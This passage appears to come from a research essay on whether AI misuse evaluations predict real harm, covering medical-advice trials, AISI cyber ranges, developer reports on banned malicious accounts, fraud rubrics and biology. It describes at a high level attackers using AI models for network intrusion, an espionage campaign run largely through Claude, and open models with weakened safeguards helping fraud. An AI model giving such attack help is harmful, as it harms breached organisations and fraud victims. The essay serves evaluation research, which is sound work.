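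The table shows that some of the loss occurred before the model answered. The model had the whole scenario when working alone, but in conversation it had only what the participant chose to mention. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models made mistakes too. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

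The rest of the loss came afterwards, when participants often left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which only about a third were right, and participants chose among them little better than chance. The scoring may exaggerate this part of the gap, because an answer counted as correct if it contained any relevant condition. This favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

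Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have revealed the problem. They tested the models on 236 medical exam benchmark questions, chosen to match the conditions in the scenarios. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' performance. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions matched to a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the participants using that model got the scenario right.

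They also replaced the participants with AI models playing patients, which is cheaper than a human trial. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people did. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than another for choosing an action, real people scored only about two or three points higher. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. The simulated patients were also too consistent, since their ten attempts at a scenario usually all succeeded or all failed.

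The participants in this trial were not ill, and it measured agreement with a panel of doctors rather than recovery. That is still much closer to what matters than an exam score. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models are now old, and no one appears to have repeated the trial with real people and newer models.

Some studies have tested newer models without users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same cases as exam-style questions and as messages in a patient's style. Average accuracy was 63.6% on the exam-style questions and 70.1% on the patient-style messages, so a question's format can change a score noticeably. But the researchers wrote the patients' messages knowing which symptoms to include.

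*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests omit the step of turning a vague complaint into a clear case, because someone has already done this before the benchmark question begins. The paper calls this the "preformulation gap". Its own experiment adds a short instruction to models similar to those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but it also has no human users, so it can't show whether a real patient would benefit.

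Testing a model without users can lead a company to overstate the benefit of its medical chatbot, and an evaluator to overstate the danger of misuse. Biology novices, for example, often scored lower with a model's help than the model did alone. The size of the error in one field can't be used to estimate it in another, and it may change with the next model. A model that asked better questions might recover much of the information that Bean's participants left out.

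### Simulated attacks on computer networks

In cybersecurity, a model can run commands on a computer itself, with almost no involvement from a user. AISI tests this in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses built in. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, in which taking over a corporate network requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

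In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of ten attempts and a simulated industrial control system in three of ten. With only ten attempts each time, the rise from three successes to six could be luck, but the longer trend is clear. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that in December two models solved AISI's hardest range, which contained no planted flaw.

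The ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders, and isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems to which it already has access. AISI plans to build ranges with active defences and to track how AI performs in tests of real systems. Companies often hire people to find weaknesses in their networks by attacking them. With permission, evaluators could have a model do the same and compare its success with its range score. That would be proper evidence of criterion validity for the technical part of an attack.

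It would not show whether criminals use the ability. For that, the evidence comes from AI developers and the authorities.

### What developers and authorities report

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker seemed to be, what the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

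More than two-thirds of these people used AI to develop tools before an attack. Only 54 of the 832 used it for the kind of work the ranges test, moving through a network they had already entered. Those 54 had higher risk scores on average than the others, and requests for help inside networks became more common in the second half of the year. The ranges therefore cover a small part of the misuse Anthropic saw, though apparently one of the more serious parts.

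Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It said attackers were working faster and more cheaply, but were not exploiting new kinds of weakness.

Test scores and reported misuse have therefore both risen, but this is weak evidence that one predicts the other, because any two things that rise over the same year or two will correlate. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Nobody has said how that growth should affect the number of attacks, so no count of attacks could contradict it.

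The timing of the data also limits the comparison. Guru and colleagues' data end just before any model finished The Last Ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases up to August 2026, but none of its cyber cases involved Mythos or Fable, the company's most capable models. Anthropic had put strong cyber safeguards on Mythos. In a plot of range scores against reported misuse, the models with the highest scores would have the fewest cases, but this would be because of the safeguards or missed cases and wouldn't be evidence that the test was wrong.

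Criminals may also be using different models from the ones evaluators worry about. The NCSC mentions cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones. A rise in attacks this autumn could therefore reflect abilities that evaluators first measured in the spring or earlier. It could equally have happened because attack software improved or because more criminals heard about that software.

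A model that fails to finish a cyber range can still contribute to a serious attack. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to carry out much of the work and broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. No model finished the range The Last Ones until five months later. The attackers had built their own software around the model and could choose their targets, whereas a model tested on a range has to attack the network it is given.

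There is even less evidence about severity. Guru and colleagues' risk score does not measure damage, and they say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The score also draws partly on Anthropic's misuse classifiers, so validating an Anthropic test against it would mean comparing the test, in part, with Anthropic's own judgment.

### Why real cases do not settle the question

Developers see only the attackers they catch, and careless attackers are presumably easier to catch. None of the reports measures this, but a simple example shows how badly it could distort the trend. Suppose a developer catches half of the careless attackers on its service and a much smaller share of the careful ones:

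| | Careless attackers | Careful attackers | Share of careful attackers caught | Accounts banned | Careful attackers among those banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 800 | 200 | 5% | 410 | 2.4% |
| Second year, with twice as many careful attackers | 800 | 400 | 5% | 420 | 4.8% |
| Second year, with better detection instead | 800 | 200 | 15% | 430 | 7.0% |

The number of bans barely changes when the number of careful attackers doubles, but better detection of the same attackers looks like a larger increase in both their number and their sophistication. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%, though they also point to the change in what attackers were asking for.

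Publication adds a second filter in the opposite direction, favouring striking cases. Anthropic chose the 832 accounts because it had enough detail to classify what they did, and it describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel, not the typical ones. Readers therefore see striking cases from a population that may over-represent clumsy attackers. A ban also prevents anyone from seeing what the attacker would have done next, as detention does in bail cases.

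Developers also have an interest in what they report, since they may want to look vigilant, show that their models are powerful, or avoid looking responsible for a crime. I see no reason to think Anthropic's accounts are false, and it has disclosed more than it had to. But outsiders can't check the accounts against the conversations, and the accounts don't cover attackers who run an open model on their own computers, where no developer monitors its use.

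The hardest part is working out what difference AI made. Anthropic's investigators judge uplift from the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but they have no comparison group. If a gang breaks into 12 companies with AI's help and would have broken into nine without it, the uplift is three companies, but the investigators see only the total of 12. The NCSC's remark that attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses is consistent both with AI mostly speeding up attacks that would have happened anyway and with AI enabling people who could never have carried out such attacks before.

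Model outages might provide a rough comparison. If a popular model went offline for a day and a certain kind of attack became rarer, that would suggest the attackers depended on the model. But an outage with no effect would prove little, because attackers might wait or switch to another model.

### Fraud: expert ratings instead of losses

Tests of AI misuse in fraud are hard to check against real outcomes, although fraud's many victims and their financial losses should make this easier than for espionage. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* explains that fraudsters hide what they do, and that reports often omit which model the fraudsters used. AISI therefore tested the models' answers instead.

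AISI's evaluation covers romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. For each, testers played a non-technical individual, a technically skilled one or an organised group, and put a series of requests to the model. AISI ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 models. It scored the answers with rubrics it wrote with law-enforcement experts, which covered whether a fraudster could use the material directly and whether it improved on a basic web search. Of the answers, 88.5% scored low on direct usability and 67.5% scored low on improvement over a web search. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialist insight.

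AISI concludes that text-based models give limited help with fraud. Its averages across models don't quite support this conclusion, because they depend on which models were tested. Nearly all the useful answers came from open models whose safeguards someone had weakened or removed. Adding ten more models that refuse everything would lower the average but make fraud no harder, since a fraudster needs only one model that helps. A better measure of the risk would be how much help the most helpful model gives.

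AISI also found that larger and newer models were no more helpful to fraudsters than smaller and older ones, and attributes the differences between models to safety training. That explanation is reasonable for the models as released, but when a capable model refuses, the test doesn't measure how much it would help if someone removed its safeguards.

The rubrics reflect what experienced investigators think would work, and nobody has checked them against actual losses. In the petition experiments, the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that got people to act, so highly rated scam messages may not be the ones that get people to send money. Researchers could safely test part of the link between ratings and losses by using the harmless imitation scam emails that many employers already send their staff, to see whether messages with higher ratings fool more people. This test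 would miss the later stages of a romance scam, in which the fraudster may spend months gaining the victim's trust.

### How much carries over to biology

The size of AI's advantage in persuasion implies nothing about weapons. A persuasive model acts directly on its target, in minutes, and the target needs no skill to respond. When a model helps someone make a virus, the result depends on that person's own lab work over weeks or months. The petition study's method of testing its surrogate does carry over. It measured the surrogate and the outcome together under many different treatments, and SecureBio's proposed correlates of uplift would need the same kind of evidence.

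Medical advice is the closest of the three areas to biological misuse, because in both the model advises an untrained person who has to describe the problem and then decide what to believe. Participants in the two trials made mistakes that look similar. Some of Active Site's participants chose DNA fragments that could never have worked, and Bean's participants left out symptoms or ignored a correct suggestion.

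But Bean's participants were paid £2.25 for a short conversation and never found out whether they were right. A novice in a laboratory can see that the cells have died, ask the model why, and try again the next day. I therefore expect a smaller gap between the model and its user on laboratory steps that fail visibly and quickly, and a larger one on steps where a mistake stays hidden for weeks. An attacker would probably also try harder than a survey participant. AI has more room to improve on the comparison group when the task is growing a virus, because few people know how to do that, while most know something about headaches. Bean and colleagues warn that their results might not hold for rare conditions.

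Cyberattacks differ most from biological attacks in how quickly attackers get feedback and how many people want to attack. A hacker learns within seconds whether a command worked, can repeat it thousands of times, and can copy a successful tool for free. Many people also have a financial motive to hack, so some may soon use any new ability that AI gives them. Few people want to cause an epidemic, and their number might not grow as models improve. A rise in AI-assisted hacking is therefore poor evidence that biological attacks will follow.

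The problems with incident reports apply much more directly to biological misuse. Anthropic could study hundreds of malicious accounts in one year, but nobody can say how many more attacks a given score on a cyber range implies. Biological misuse would leave far fewer cases to study, and evaluators can't compensate by attempting a real attack with permission, as they can on a company's network.
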